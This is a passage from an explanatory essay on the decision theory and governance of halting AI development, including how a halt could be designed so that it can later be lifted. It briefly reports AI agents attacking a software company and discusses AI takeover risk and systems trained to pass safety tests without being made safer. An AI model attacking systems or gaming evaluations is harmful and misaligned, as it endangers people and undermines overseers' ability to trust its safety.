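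A critic objected that Bostrom never proposed anything so strong, since his 2013 paper calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb is neither true nor false, but it is useful if it gives good answers more often than other rules people might adopt. The critic also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures leave less than a tenth of the value and so count as existential catastrophes themselves. MacAskill and Assadi show that there may be better actions than those maxipok recommends, but the critic wanted practical guidance on finding them. Another reader added that rival governments may agree not to end the world, but will find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last.

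These are good reasons to keep maxipok for choosing broad priorities, but weaker reasons to rely on it when deciding whether to halt. Halting and proceeding may differ by only a few percentage points, so a rule that ignores a permanent loss of 5% is too rough for that decision.

Someone who rejects maxipok could still favor a halt. MacAskill and Assadi recommend considering international agreements that delay AGI and give people more time to deliberate. If a halt led to wiser institutions and made a successful future 10% more valuable, the limit on q in the 5% example would rise from 1.1% to about 10%. The case for halting would then depend mainly on whether people used the time well, which is even harder to predict than progress in safety research.

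MacAskill and Assadi also warn that short-lived power can become permanent. A dictator who is secure for only 10 years might use that time to gain another 20, and then use AGI to rule indefinitely. This is one more reason why a halt should also bind those who enforce it.

Some people doubt that anything except extinction affects the very distant future. On their view, even the most entrenched ban would eventually disappear, so q would be zero. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this view supports maximizing the chance that a civilization originating with humans survives, which is a narrower rule than maxipok. An AI civilization that replaced humanity would count, so followers of this rule would have no reason to halt AI for fear that it might take over.

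### What if a permanently halted world is still worth something?

The test for halting gives permanent stagnation the same value as extinction. To relax this, let v be the worth of a permanently halted world, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a successful introduction is 1. Halting then has the higher expected value when

(1 − s)[(1 − q)(1 − p₁) + qv] > 1 − p₀

| Worth of a permanently halted world (v) | Limit on q if a halt lowers the risk from 20% to 5% | Limit on q if a halt lowers the risk from 5% to 2% |
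|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 0.9 | None | 13% |

If a halted world is half as good as success, halting is still the better choice at about twice the chance of entrenchment (q) that would be acceptable if a halted world were worth nothing. In the 20% example, once the value of a halted world relative to success (v) is above about 0.82, halting is better even if nobody ever lifts the halt. In the 5% example, v has to be much higher before halting is better at anything but a low q.

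People who count total well-being will put v very close to zero, because Bostrom's more cautious estimate is that the Virgo Supercluster could support ten trillion times as many people as a planet of ten billion. Others may think that adding more good lives beyond some point makes the future only slightly better. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy and free people who live in peace while science continues to advance. They write that it would intuitively have at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. A permanently halted world would lack some of that progress, but someone who shares the intuition could reasonably set v at a half.

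MacAskill and Assadi see two problems with putting an upper limit on value. First, the importance of what people do today would depend on how well distant alien civilizations are doing, because the value in those civilizations counts toward the limit. Second, badness seems to have no limit even if goodness does, because one can always imagine more beings in agony. A tiny chance of suffering on a cosmic scale could then outweigh everything good about humanity's survival, so extinction might look better than either halting or proceeding.

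Maxipok only distinguishes outcomes that are OK from those that are not, so it can't use a v of one half, and someone applying it has to decide whether a halted world is OK. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, describes an existential catastrophe as one that leaves the future "roughly as bad as human extinction". A world half as good as success does not fit that description. If that world counts as OK, a permanent halt is not a failure but a way to avoid transition risk altogether. In the 20% example, if one ignores the background risk that builds up later, a halt that was certain to last forever would have a 98% chance of an OK outcome, compared with 93% for one that was certain to end.

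A small change in how someone classifies a halted world can therefore turn a high q from the main objection to halting into an advantage. Using v avoids this jump. If v is 0.5, a permanent halt is worth 0.49, going ahead is worth 0.80, and a halt that ends is worth 0.93.

### What if AI successors are worth something too?

Barnett similarly questions how bad an AI catastrophe would be. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization behind, but AI systems that took control, or even drove humanity extinct, might still build a civilization that spread through the galaxy. Barnett argues that someone who cares impartially about all beings that can feel or have preferences should not assume this future would be worthless. He therefore thinks the usual argument for delaying AI, which relies on Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

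If a world run by such successors were worth half as much as success, and v were again zero, going ahead in the 20% example would be worth 0.90 and a halt that was certain to end would be worth 0.96. The limit on q would then fall from 14% to about 6%. In the 5% example, going ahead would be worth 0.975 and halting at most 0.970, so halting would be worse at any q.

Barnett calls human extinction a terrible outcome for the people alive at the time, but argues that their interests also include the medical advances that a delay would postpone. He accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay by showing that AI systems would lack consciousness or would cause great suffering, but complains that supporters of delay rarely make that case.

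Some readers replied that the burden of proof was on Barnett, because nobody knows whether AI systems will have experiences or preferences that matter morally, while people can be fairly confident that humans do. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetrical, because an AI civilization could also be much better than a human one. But to justify a value of a half, he would need an argument about which futures are likely. If the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, a civilization that pursues some other goal would create almost no value by comparison.

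Other critics argued that each human generation passes on much of its biology and culture, so its successors care about many of the same things. They saw no reason to expect this of an AI that had seized control. Barnett replied that real AI systems will not have arbitrary goals, since they learn from human writing and from training that humans design. Some readers said they value the continuation of humanity for its own sake. That view is consistent, but it is not the impartial concern for well-being on which Bostrom based his 2003 argument.

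Maxipok can already accommodate part of Barnett's objection. MacAskill and Assadi count an AI takeover as an existential catastrophe when it leads to a future of almost no value, even if some humans survive. A takeover that led to a flourishing AI civilization might not count. If it doesn't, transition risk is lower than the chance that AI takes control, and anyone who uses the chance of takeover as p₀ will overestimate the benefit of a halt.

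Halting looks worse if AI successors have some value, and better if a halted world does. If both are worth half as much as success, the limit on q in the 20% example is about 12%, close to the original 14%. In the 5% example, halting is worse even if it is certain to end, and the value of a halted world matters only if the halt becomes permanent, so going ahead is still better at any q.

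## What do other cautious decision rules say when both choices may be irreversible?

Maxipok compares probabilities, and nobody has good estimates of them. Some older rules for dangerous technologies need few probabilities or none. These rules were developed mainly with nuclear power and pollution in mind, where holding back usually looked like the safe choice.

An example shows how these rules work when holding back is also dangerous. If society introduces a technology now, there is a 5% chance that everyone dies. If society halts, there is a 3% chance that nobody ever lifts the halt; otherwise, the halt ends once researchers have removed the danger. Maxipok favors halting because it gives a 97% chance of an acceptable outcome, compared with 95% for introducing the technology now.

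### Putting survival first

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people's power to change the world was growing faster than their ability to foresee the results. He concluded that nobody may ever stake the "existence or essence of man as a whole" on the outcome of an action. *Technology, Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, describes this ban as a counterweight to unlimited trust in technological progress.

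Jonas also proposed that when a forecast of catastrophe and a forecast of success are equally well founded, decision-makers should act on the forecast of catastrophe. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) interprets this as advice about what to do rather than what to believe. Homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Similarly, a doctor treating moderate acne might have to choose between a drug that brings some relief and one that has a 90% chance of curing the patient and a 10% chance of killing them. The doctor should prescribe the weaker drug, even though the stronger one would probably turn out better.

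In the example, Jonas's ban rules out going ahead, and would still do so if the chance of extinction were 0.5%, as long as the danger was well founded. A permanent halt does not in itself violate the ban. Jonas allowed that a statesman might risk a whole nation to avert an extreme evil, but not to reach a better future, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. People in a stagnant world would be living without the greatest good.

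The word "essence" complicates this verdict, because a halt that only a police state could maintain might destroy much of what makes life human. Yet Jonas considered whether tyranny, and even deceiving the public, might be necessary to stop an ecological crisis. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, reads those passages as warnings meant to make people change voluntarily while they still can. On that reading, the ban counts against both permanent repression and the technology.

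Rendall notes that Jonas's argument depends on unequal stakes, because people who gamble with extinction risk a potentially infinite loss for generally finite gains. But anyone who accepts Bostrom's 2003 estimate of what humanity could achieve in space will think that a permanent halt loses nearly as much as extinction. If they apply Jonas's ban to both losses, it forbids both choices.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

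*Maximin* is a rule for choosing without probabilities: compare the worst outcome of each option and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it would be absurd, since almost anything a person does could end in death. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts it in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), using conditions that he adapts from John Rawls:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
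- They care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
- The outcomes they consider are all realistic.

Suppose that the 5% and 3% in the example are only guesses, so that the condition about probabilities holds. If stagnation counts as survival, maximin favors halting, because the worst outcome of halting is a world much like today's and the worst outcome of going ahead is extinction. Someone who regards stagnation as a catastrophe will reject the condition about gains, because nearly everything they value lies above the guaranteed minimum. For them, both options also have an unacceptable outcome, so neither is cautious.

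If stagnation is exactly as bad as extinction, maximin ranks going ahead and halting equally. One could break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, success now and success after a delay. This would favor going ahead to save a few years, however likely extinction was. If stagnation is even slightly better than extinction, maximin favors halting, however likely the halt is to become permanent. A small change in how someone values a stagnant world therefore reverses the decision, much as it does under maxipok.

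If stagnation counts as survival, maximin also oddly ranks a permanent halt above a pause that works as planned. The example assumes that researchers remove the danger completely, but in practice some risk would remain when a pause ended, so the worst outcome of pausing would still be extinction. Relinquishment avoids that outcome, at least if dangers from other causes are too remote to count, and maximin gives no weight to the option to proceed later.

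The choice that maximin favors depends heavily on which disasters people think to include. Jon Elster's *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power* (1979) finds that nuclear power has a worse worst case than fossil power, so maximin favors fossil power. Thirty years later, the economist Martin Weitzman warned of a small chance that the planet could warm by ten or even twenty degrees. If that outcome is included, it is no longer obvious which kind of power has the worse worst case. Anyone who compares a technology's worst case with an ordinary, temporary halt similarly leaves out the possibility that the halt leads to lasting stagnation.

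*There is no core to precaution* argues, against Gardiner, that no single rule or formula can capture precaution. It proposes several practices from navigation that together fit people's intuitions about caution better. If that is right, the tie in this example is a defect of maximin and does not show that caution is useless here.

### Does strong precaution forbid every option?

Governments have adopted precautionary principles of very different strengths. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the best-known example, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Both sides of the argument about halting could accept that. Under the United Nations' much stronger World Charter for Nature, from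 1982, activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential harms.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralyzing because they forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, strict testing of new medicines protects patients from side effects, but other patients die while they wait. Similarly, strong precaution forbids both introducing the technology in the example, because it might cause extinction, and halting it, because the halt might never end. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest. People can easily picture extinction, but few have a clear image of the good future that a permanent halt would prevent.

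Paralysis is even harder to escape if a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, because even a tiny chance of it then has infinite weight. Rendall takes an example from the philosopher Neil Manson, in which cuts in greenhouse gas emissions cause a depression, the depression brings militarists to power, and the militarists start a nuclear war. If the loss is infinite, this possibility counts as much against cutting emissions as runaway warming counts against continuing them. If the loss is enormous but finite, probabilities matter again, and continued emissions are much more likely than cuts to cause a catastrophe.

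Rendall would therefore restrict Jonas's ban to a few truly apocalyptic risks with a well-understood cause. Gardiner's conditions also narrow the principle by excluding unrealistic outcomes and cases where people know the odds. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* defends precaution more generally, conjecturing that it can still serve as a coherent rule for choosing between actions.

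Narrowing the principle resolves the conflict if only one of the two dangers is realistic. Biologists understand how an engineered virus could spread around the world, whereas the evidence that bans can outlast their purpose covers only decades. A supporter of halting can therefore argue that permanent stagnation is too speculative to count as an apocalyptic risk. For some technologies, however, the theory of how they would cause extinction is just as speculative.

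Ignoring permanent stagnation just because it probably won't happen would also be a mistake. Rendall describes a homeowner with two advisers. The first puts the yearly chance of a devastating fire at 1 in 10,000, and the second at 1 in 1,000. Extra insurance costs $200 a year and would pay $500,000 after such a fire. The homeowner thinks the first adviser is 60% likely to be right. By that adviser's estimate, the insurance is worth only $50 a year, but the weighted average of the two estimates makes it worth $230, so the homeowner should buy it.

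The same method applies to halts. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a theory on which one halt in 1,000 becomes permanent, and 10% confident in a theory on which 30% do. Their overall estimate of q, the probability that a halt becomes permanent, is about 3.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the theory they consider unlikely. They should estimate the risk of extinction the same way, including theories they doubt.

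Rendall defends Jonas's ban as a rule that people should follow without calculating the costs and benefits each time, because following it usually leads to the best results. But when both choices risk an apocalyptic loss, the ban cannot settle which to make, and people have to weigh probabilities, costs and benefits after all.

### Putting flexibility first

Writing about nuclear power in the early 1980s, the political theorist Robert Goodin doubted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could handle waste that remains dangerous for thousands of years. One of the rules he proposed instead was to "keep the options open" by preferring reversible choices to irreversible ones. A country that holds off on reactors can still build them later, but once it has run them it cannot unmake the waste.

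A rule that only counts lost options strongly favors halting in the example. If nobody can withdraw the technology, going ahead always ends the option of living without it, even in the 95% of cases that turn out well, while halting ends the option of having it in only 3% of cases. But few people would pay to keep the option of living without antibiotics, so the rule needs some way of judging which options are worth keeping. Extinction is the worst outcome by any such standard, because it ends every option. A permanent halt ends only one, but most of the other valuable options may depend on it.

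David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, asked how easily a society could correct a decision that proved wrong. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is best known for the "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

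*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects of a new technology are hard to know early because the technology is still changing. The effects become visible only as companies turn it into products, sell it widely and build it into social and economic life, and by then many people depend on it.

Since Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this, he recommended decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can repair that damage without great expense. Genus and Stirling point out that he also recommended, among other things, keeping several technologies available so that society does not rely on any one. A system of many small units leaves more choices open than a system of a few very large units that need specialized, expensive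 infrastructure. Genus and Stirling add that people can sometimes avoid big mistakes by studying similar decisions, even when they know little about how the new technology will work.

### Is a halt or a slow start easier to correct?

Collingridge's standard applies to halts as well as technologies. The table compares halting a technology that is actually good with slowly introducing one that is actually dangerous.

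| Question | Mistaken halt | Mistaken slow start |
|---|---|---|
| How soon would people notice? | Perhaps never, if only use can show that the technology is safe | Early if the harm is gradual, too late if it is sudden |
| What would the mistake cost in the meantime? | The benefits lost in each year of delay | A small part of the full harm, unless a small trial can cause all of it |
| How would they correct it? | Lift the halt and rebuild any lost skills | Withdraw the technology before people depend on it or it spreads on its own |

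As with small trials, the answer depends on whether the first use could cause the full harm. A slow start is easier to correct than a halt for a crop like Bt brinjal, but a halt is easier to correct for a self-spreading virus. A halt is also easier to correct in the example if the 5% chance of extinction is present from the first use.

In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) studies nuclear power in India, France and the United States and concludes that a technology is reversible only if society can stop developing and using it and can also undo its bad effects. Both are matters of degree. A country with a few small reactors may find it easy to stop building them but would still have to deal with the radioactive waste.

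Halts also vary in how hard they are to end and how much irreversible harm they do. Some are easy to end but lead to deaths. Others, like the whaling moratorium, are very hard to end but do little damage that would need undoing.

Bergen draws on the idea that introducing any new technology is a social experiment, a form of learning by doing. Engineers cannot fully simulate how a nuclear reactor will behave in an earthquake or a tsunami, and there have been few meltdowns to study. Bergen concludes that countries can still introduce new technologies, but should do so in ways that let people learn about the dangers, and should remain able to stop.

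A halt can also create its own version of Collingridge's dilemma. In the first year, a government can easily lift the halt but has learned little that would justify doing so. Decades later, it may know that the halt was a mistake, but the halt may be entrenched by then. The argument that a halt is the correctable choice therefore tends to weaken over time.

### The reversal test

A preference for halting might also come from *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer an option just because it is already in place. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, although nobody had chosen their gift.

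Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would be bad too, they should explain why the current amount is about right. If they cannot, bias is a likely explanation for their view. The main example is human intelligence. Most people who oppose raising it would also oppose lowering it, yet there is no obvious reason why the present level should be best.

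Someone who wants to keep technology permanently at today's level faces the same challenge. Few people would want to go back to the technology of 1950. If both going back and going forward would be bad, anyone who wants to stop has to explain why progress should end exactly at today's level.

One possible argument for halting is that going forward might be irreversible. Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks and costs of a change can be good reasons against it, even when the new state would be better. These reasons also apply here, because transition risk comes from introducing the technology. They justify delaying a dangerous step, but they weaken as researchers make it safer. They do not show that today's level of technology is best, so they cannot by themselves justify a permanent halt.

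Bostrom and Ord also describe a "double reversal test". Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors offset this with a treatment that permanently raises it by the same amount. Years later, the chemical disappears, so people are about to become more intelligent than they ever were. If nobody would want to prevent that, it is hard to argue that raising intelligence would have been bad in the first place.

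This version of the test is less useful for technologies with a high transition risk. People who survived the introduction of superintelligence and enjoyed its benefits would probably not want to give it up, but that would not show that introducing it had been wise. Similarly, a patient cured by the stronger acne drug would not want the acne back, even if taking the drug had been too risky.

A better test is to keep the risks the same and change the starting point. Suppose a halt has been in force for 50 years. Lifting it carries a 5% chance of extinction, and extending it carries a 3% chance that it never ends. Someone who would extend this halt but would not have imposed a new one with the same risks is probably favoring the status quo. The same bias can work against a halt when companies are already developing a technology quickly, because continued development is then the status quo and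 a halt looks drastic.

A preference for halting passes this test if a halt is much easier to undo than the technology, because that difference is a reason for the preference other than bias. If the halt would be almost as hard to undo, its supporters need another argument, such as that extinction is more likely or that a stagnant world would still be worth having.

### Where the rules agree

The table applies four of the rules to the example, assuming that the technology could cause extinction on its first use.

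| Rule | Going ahead now | A halt that will end once the danger is gone | A halt that will never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas's ban | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, unless it destroys the "essence of man" |
| Gardiner's maximin | Rejected if stagnation is bearable | Preferred | Preferred to going ahead if stagnation is bearable, otherwise no clear answer |
| Goodin's open options | Rejected | Preferred | Rejected |
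| Collingridge's easy correction | Rejected | Preferred | Rejected |

All four rules permit a halt that is certain to end once the danger is gone. They differ on a permanent halt because they rest on different views of what makes extinction so bad. A permanent halt avoids the worst outcome if extinction is bad because humanity no longer exists, but it does some of the same damage if extinction is bad mainly because it takes away every later choice. People who take the second view can support a halt only if they have good reason to think someone will be able to end it.

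## How can a halt be designed so that it can be lifted?

How hard a halt is to lift depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. Some halts lapse unless their supporters renew them, while others continue until their opponents win a vote. The whaling moratorium continues unless three-quarters of the votes favor new quotas. If continuing it had required three-quarters instead, just over a quarter of the members could have ended it. Designers can choose this default, who may change it, and on what evidence. However, making a halt easier to lift often makes it easier to abandon too early.

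### Three forms of pause

Bostrom compares three ways of pausing AI. The leading developer can use up its lead taking extra precautions, a government can impose a moratorium, or many governments can agree on an international prohibition.

| Form | What ends it | Who can prolong it | How it might fail early | Risk of permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader uses up its lead | A competitor catches up and goes ahead | The competitor, by pausing too | The lead is too short | Very low |
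| Government moratorium | An expiry date or a new decision | The government | Work moves abroad or into secret | Higher, especially after a mass campaign against AI |
| International prohibition | Members agree to end it, or leave | Any member whose consent is necessary | Members cheat, or some states refuse to join | Highest if enforcement is tight |

A pause by the leading developer hardly needs a provision for lifting it, because it is very unlikely to become permanent. A competitor that catches up may also pause, but the more developers reach the same level, the more likely it is that one will go ahead. Such a pause is also too short to solve problems that take years.

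A government moratorium can last longer because it binds the leader's domestic competitors too. Bostrom worries that it might exempt national security, which would push AI work into military projects with less democratic oversight. Such an exemption could also weaken the government's reasons to lift the moratorium, since officials would have the technology while everyone else went without it.

An international prohibition could give researchers the most time, but Bostrom also describes a narrower agreement. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centers were idle.

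A long halt is harder to justify if a short pause is available. In the earlier example, where a long halt lowers transition risk from 20% to 5%, the halt is better than going ahead at once if q is below 14%. But if a pause of a few months would lower the risk to 15% and could not become permanent, the long halt would be the better choice only if q were below about 9%. If the short pause lowered the risk to 10%, q would have to be below about 3%.

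An international halt also has to hold until the danger has passed. Carlsmith thinks this may be easier than people expect, because AI development need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating no matter what the other does. In one of his examples, a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, which could easily outweigh the advantage of winning.

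The incentive to hold back would weaken as the technology became safer. If research cut the risk from rushing from 50% to 15%, and the risk with mutual restraint stayed at 10%, rushing would add only five percentage points of risk. The weaker incentive makes a permanent halt less likely, but the halt could also end in a race before anyone had approved the next step.

### Expiry dates

If a halt has an expiry date, its supporters have to win a vote to renew it. Suppose each vote has a 90% chance of renewing the halt. With annual votes, the halt has a 39% chance of lasting ten years and almost no chance of lasting a century. With a vote every five years, it has a 90% chance of lasting ten years and a 14% chance of lasting a century. A first term of ten years followed by annual votes would give researchers a decade and leave almost no chance that the halt would last a century.

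These figures assume that legislators reconsider the halt each time. If renewal became a habit and each annual vote had a 99% chance of passing, the halt would have a 37% chance of lasting a century.

Expiry dates have a mixed record of ending laws. The US Congress let its ban on certain semi-automatic rifles lapse in 2004, ten years after passing it. But when 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 at first needed renewal every six months. Parliament renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent law.

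American states tried expiry dates on a larger scale. Starting in 1976, about three dozen states passed laws that would close public agencies unless the legislature renewed them. Several states later suspended or repealed these laws. Texas kept its version and has closed dozens of agencies, although most are renewed after review.

These examples suggest that an expiry date works best when a law has organized opponents and legislators do not fear blame for what happens after it lapses. A halt on AI would have wealthy opponents, but voters might blame any legislator who let it lapse shortly before a disaster. The examples don't show how often expiry dates end laws in general.

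A halt can also expire when the evidence favors continuing it. In the worked example, a test reveals whether a technology is good or disastrous. Good news has a 90% chance, and keeping the halt in place after it forfeits a benefit of 90. Bad news has a 10% chance, and letting the halt lapse after it leads to a loss of 500. Each percentage point of risk that the halt outlasts good news therefore lowers the expected value by 0.81, while each point of risk that it lapses despite bad news lowers it by 0.5. If the two mistakes are equally likely, automatic expiry is the better default here, unless the loss from a disaster is more than 810.

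### Exit conditions

Supporters of a halt can also tie its end to evidence instead of a date. This works only if developers can meet the condition and somebody can check whether they have.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 open letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers ask for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates.

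The wording doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, which countries' citizens have to agree, or who decides. A comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites a poll in which 64% of people opposed developing superhuman AI before someone proves it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. If public support depends on proof, it may be even harder to obtain than scientific consensus. The signers may also want different things. One of them, writing in Asia Times, describes the Statement as a call for a global ban rather than a temporary pause, although it includes conditions for lifting the prohibition.

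*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests more specific conditions:

- a strong research field with a years-long record of solving problems in *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
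- a cautious development project under global monitoring

World leaders might also require progress on unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability before lifting the halt. Each added condition could reduce a real danger, but would also make the halt harder to lift. Suppose the world has an 80% chance of meeting any one condition within 20 years, independently of the others. Adding these three conditions to the original four would then lower the chance of meeting all of them in that time from 41% to 21%.

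Carlsmith warns against demanding a formal proof of safety, or near-total consensus, before lifting a halt. Other dangers continue during a halt, so he would weigh the gains and losses of each further year. He estimates that another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. The lower figure offsets the risk of other existential catastrophes, and the higher one roughly offsets the yearly risk of death for people now alive.

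Unlike an absolute standard, this one allows for slow progress. If research stalls while the risk is still 10%, a rule that requires a risk below 1% would keep the halt in place indefinitely, while Carlsmith's comparison would eventually favor ending it. But officials would have to estimate how much safer the next year would make AI, and people who wanted to continue or end the halt could easily skew the estimate in their favor. Bostrom similarly thinks that allowing AGI once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that sensible standards would be hard to specify precisely.

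### "Pause to do what?"

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. He was responding to a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Sanders quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents. Patel replied by asking "Pause to do what?" and said that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover.

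Patel would support a pause to make sure that AI systems about to begin a rapid cycle of self-improvement were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. Meeting those requirements could serve as the exit condition. Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, which needs no exit condition. By the definitions used here, he is asking for a pause on some AI systems and the relinquishment of others.

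How long a pause needs to last depends on its purpose. Carlsmith would use the time mainly for alignment research, much of it done by AI systems, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced people solve the problem. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Running detailed copies of human brains on computers might eventually be faster, but he thinks that technology is still far away. A government that adopted a three-year halt to pursue either of these technologies would almost certainly have to extend it.

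Some supporters of a pause argue that developers are not owed exit criteria in advance. In their view, people who want to do something that might kill everyone have to show that it is safe, and others may ask them to stop before anyone knows what evidence would be enough. Similarly, an inspector who finds cracks in a bridge closes it before engineers have planned the repair. If officials set criteria too early, they might also test for the wrong dangers, or companies might train their systems to pass the tests without making them safer.

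This is a good reason to begin a halt without final criteria, but it doesn't justify leaving open who will write them or when. Drug regulators require companies to show that a medicine is safe, but they also tell them what kinds of trials to run. A government could halt AI development at once and give a named agency a year to publish the conditions for resuming. The American halt on gain-of-function funding began before officials had written the rules under which it was later lifted.

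### Who can approve the next step?

Carlsmith calls stopping AI development "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". He argues that a system of restraint should usually be able to do both, while also allowing safety research and harmless uses of AI. He accepts that red-lighting alone might be worthwhile if the danger were extreme and anything else were too complicated to organize.

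He also prefers a lasting system of approvals to one long pause followed by unrestricted development. Developers would need approval at each new level of capability, and regulators could adjust their standards as evidence arrived or as unapproved projects caught up. Regulators could then allow some progress without first declaring the whole problem solved.

Within one country, approval could work much as it does for aircraft. A company would submit a *safety case* to a government agency that builds no AI of its own. The safety case would be a structured argument that the company's next step is safe enough. The agency would keep the company's secrets, and companies could still compete. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could make this work.

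He thinks approval would be much harder between rival countries. Suppose American developers want to train a more powerful system and have to reveal their methods to an international agency. If some of the agency's staff come from China or secretly work for it, American officials will assume that the methods have leaked. Secret projects could then use those methods, which would shorten the time the halt could hold. Inspectors enforcing a ban on a training run, by contrast, need to know only whether someone is carrying it out, not how the resulting system works.

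Countries could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but the leading country would lose its advantage. Carlsmith suggests that more neutral evaluators, or AI tools for checking safety cases, might help, though nobody has yet shown that either would be enough. An international agreement is therefore likely to begin with a working system for blocking development and only a promise of one for approving it, so a halt could become permanent even if every member wanted it to end.

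A single project, or a single dominant country, could approve its own next step without revealing anything to rivals. But whoever controlled that project or country would hold both the technology and the power to deny it to others. This concentration of power is one of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint. National aviation regulators can approve aircraft without controlling an airline, but AI has no equivalent neutral world authority. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses to prevent entrenchment. He also worries that democracies might restrain themselves and lose their lead to authoritarian states, but notes that unrestrained development could concentrate power too.

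The draft agreement gives control to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and can add members later. The number of parties is meant to stay small enough to make changes easy. Surprise inspections would need the council's consensus. If lifting restrictions needed consensus too, either country alone could keep the halt going, and each new member with a veto would make the halt harder to end.

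### What should continue during a halt?

A halt on all research would keep people from gaining the knowledge needed to end it, but allowing research can also help people break the halt. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a halt, but Carlsmith doubts that governments could enforce one for decades. He thinks a few years may be feasible, and expects those years to be the most valuable for safety research.

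Under the draft agreement, governments would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and monitor and approve those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Many recent systems, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, exceeded the upper limit. People could continue to use existing AI, and the agreement makes exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Officials could lift the halt gradually by changing both limits later.

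The agreement would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise let ever smaller training runs produce dangerous systems. But the ban would also affect people whose work might make AI safer. The drafters would keep the ban as narrow as possible. They estimate that fewer than 100,000 people have the skills to contribute to the banned research.

If governments destroyed existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would give other countries time to intervene, but it would also delay an approved restart. The drafters instead propose keeping the chips and monitoring them, which makes the halt easier to lift but also easier to break.

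At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as those that predict protein structures. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under his plan companies could still sell access to existing models, and would work on reliability and security and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This would preserve some of the revenue and skills needed for a restart, but Hendrycks set no end date. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing the ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

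### Slowing down instead of stopping

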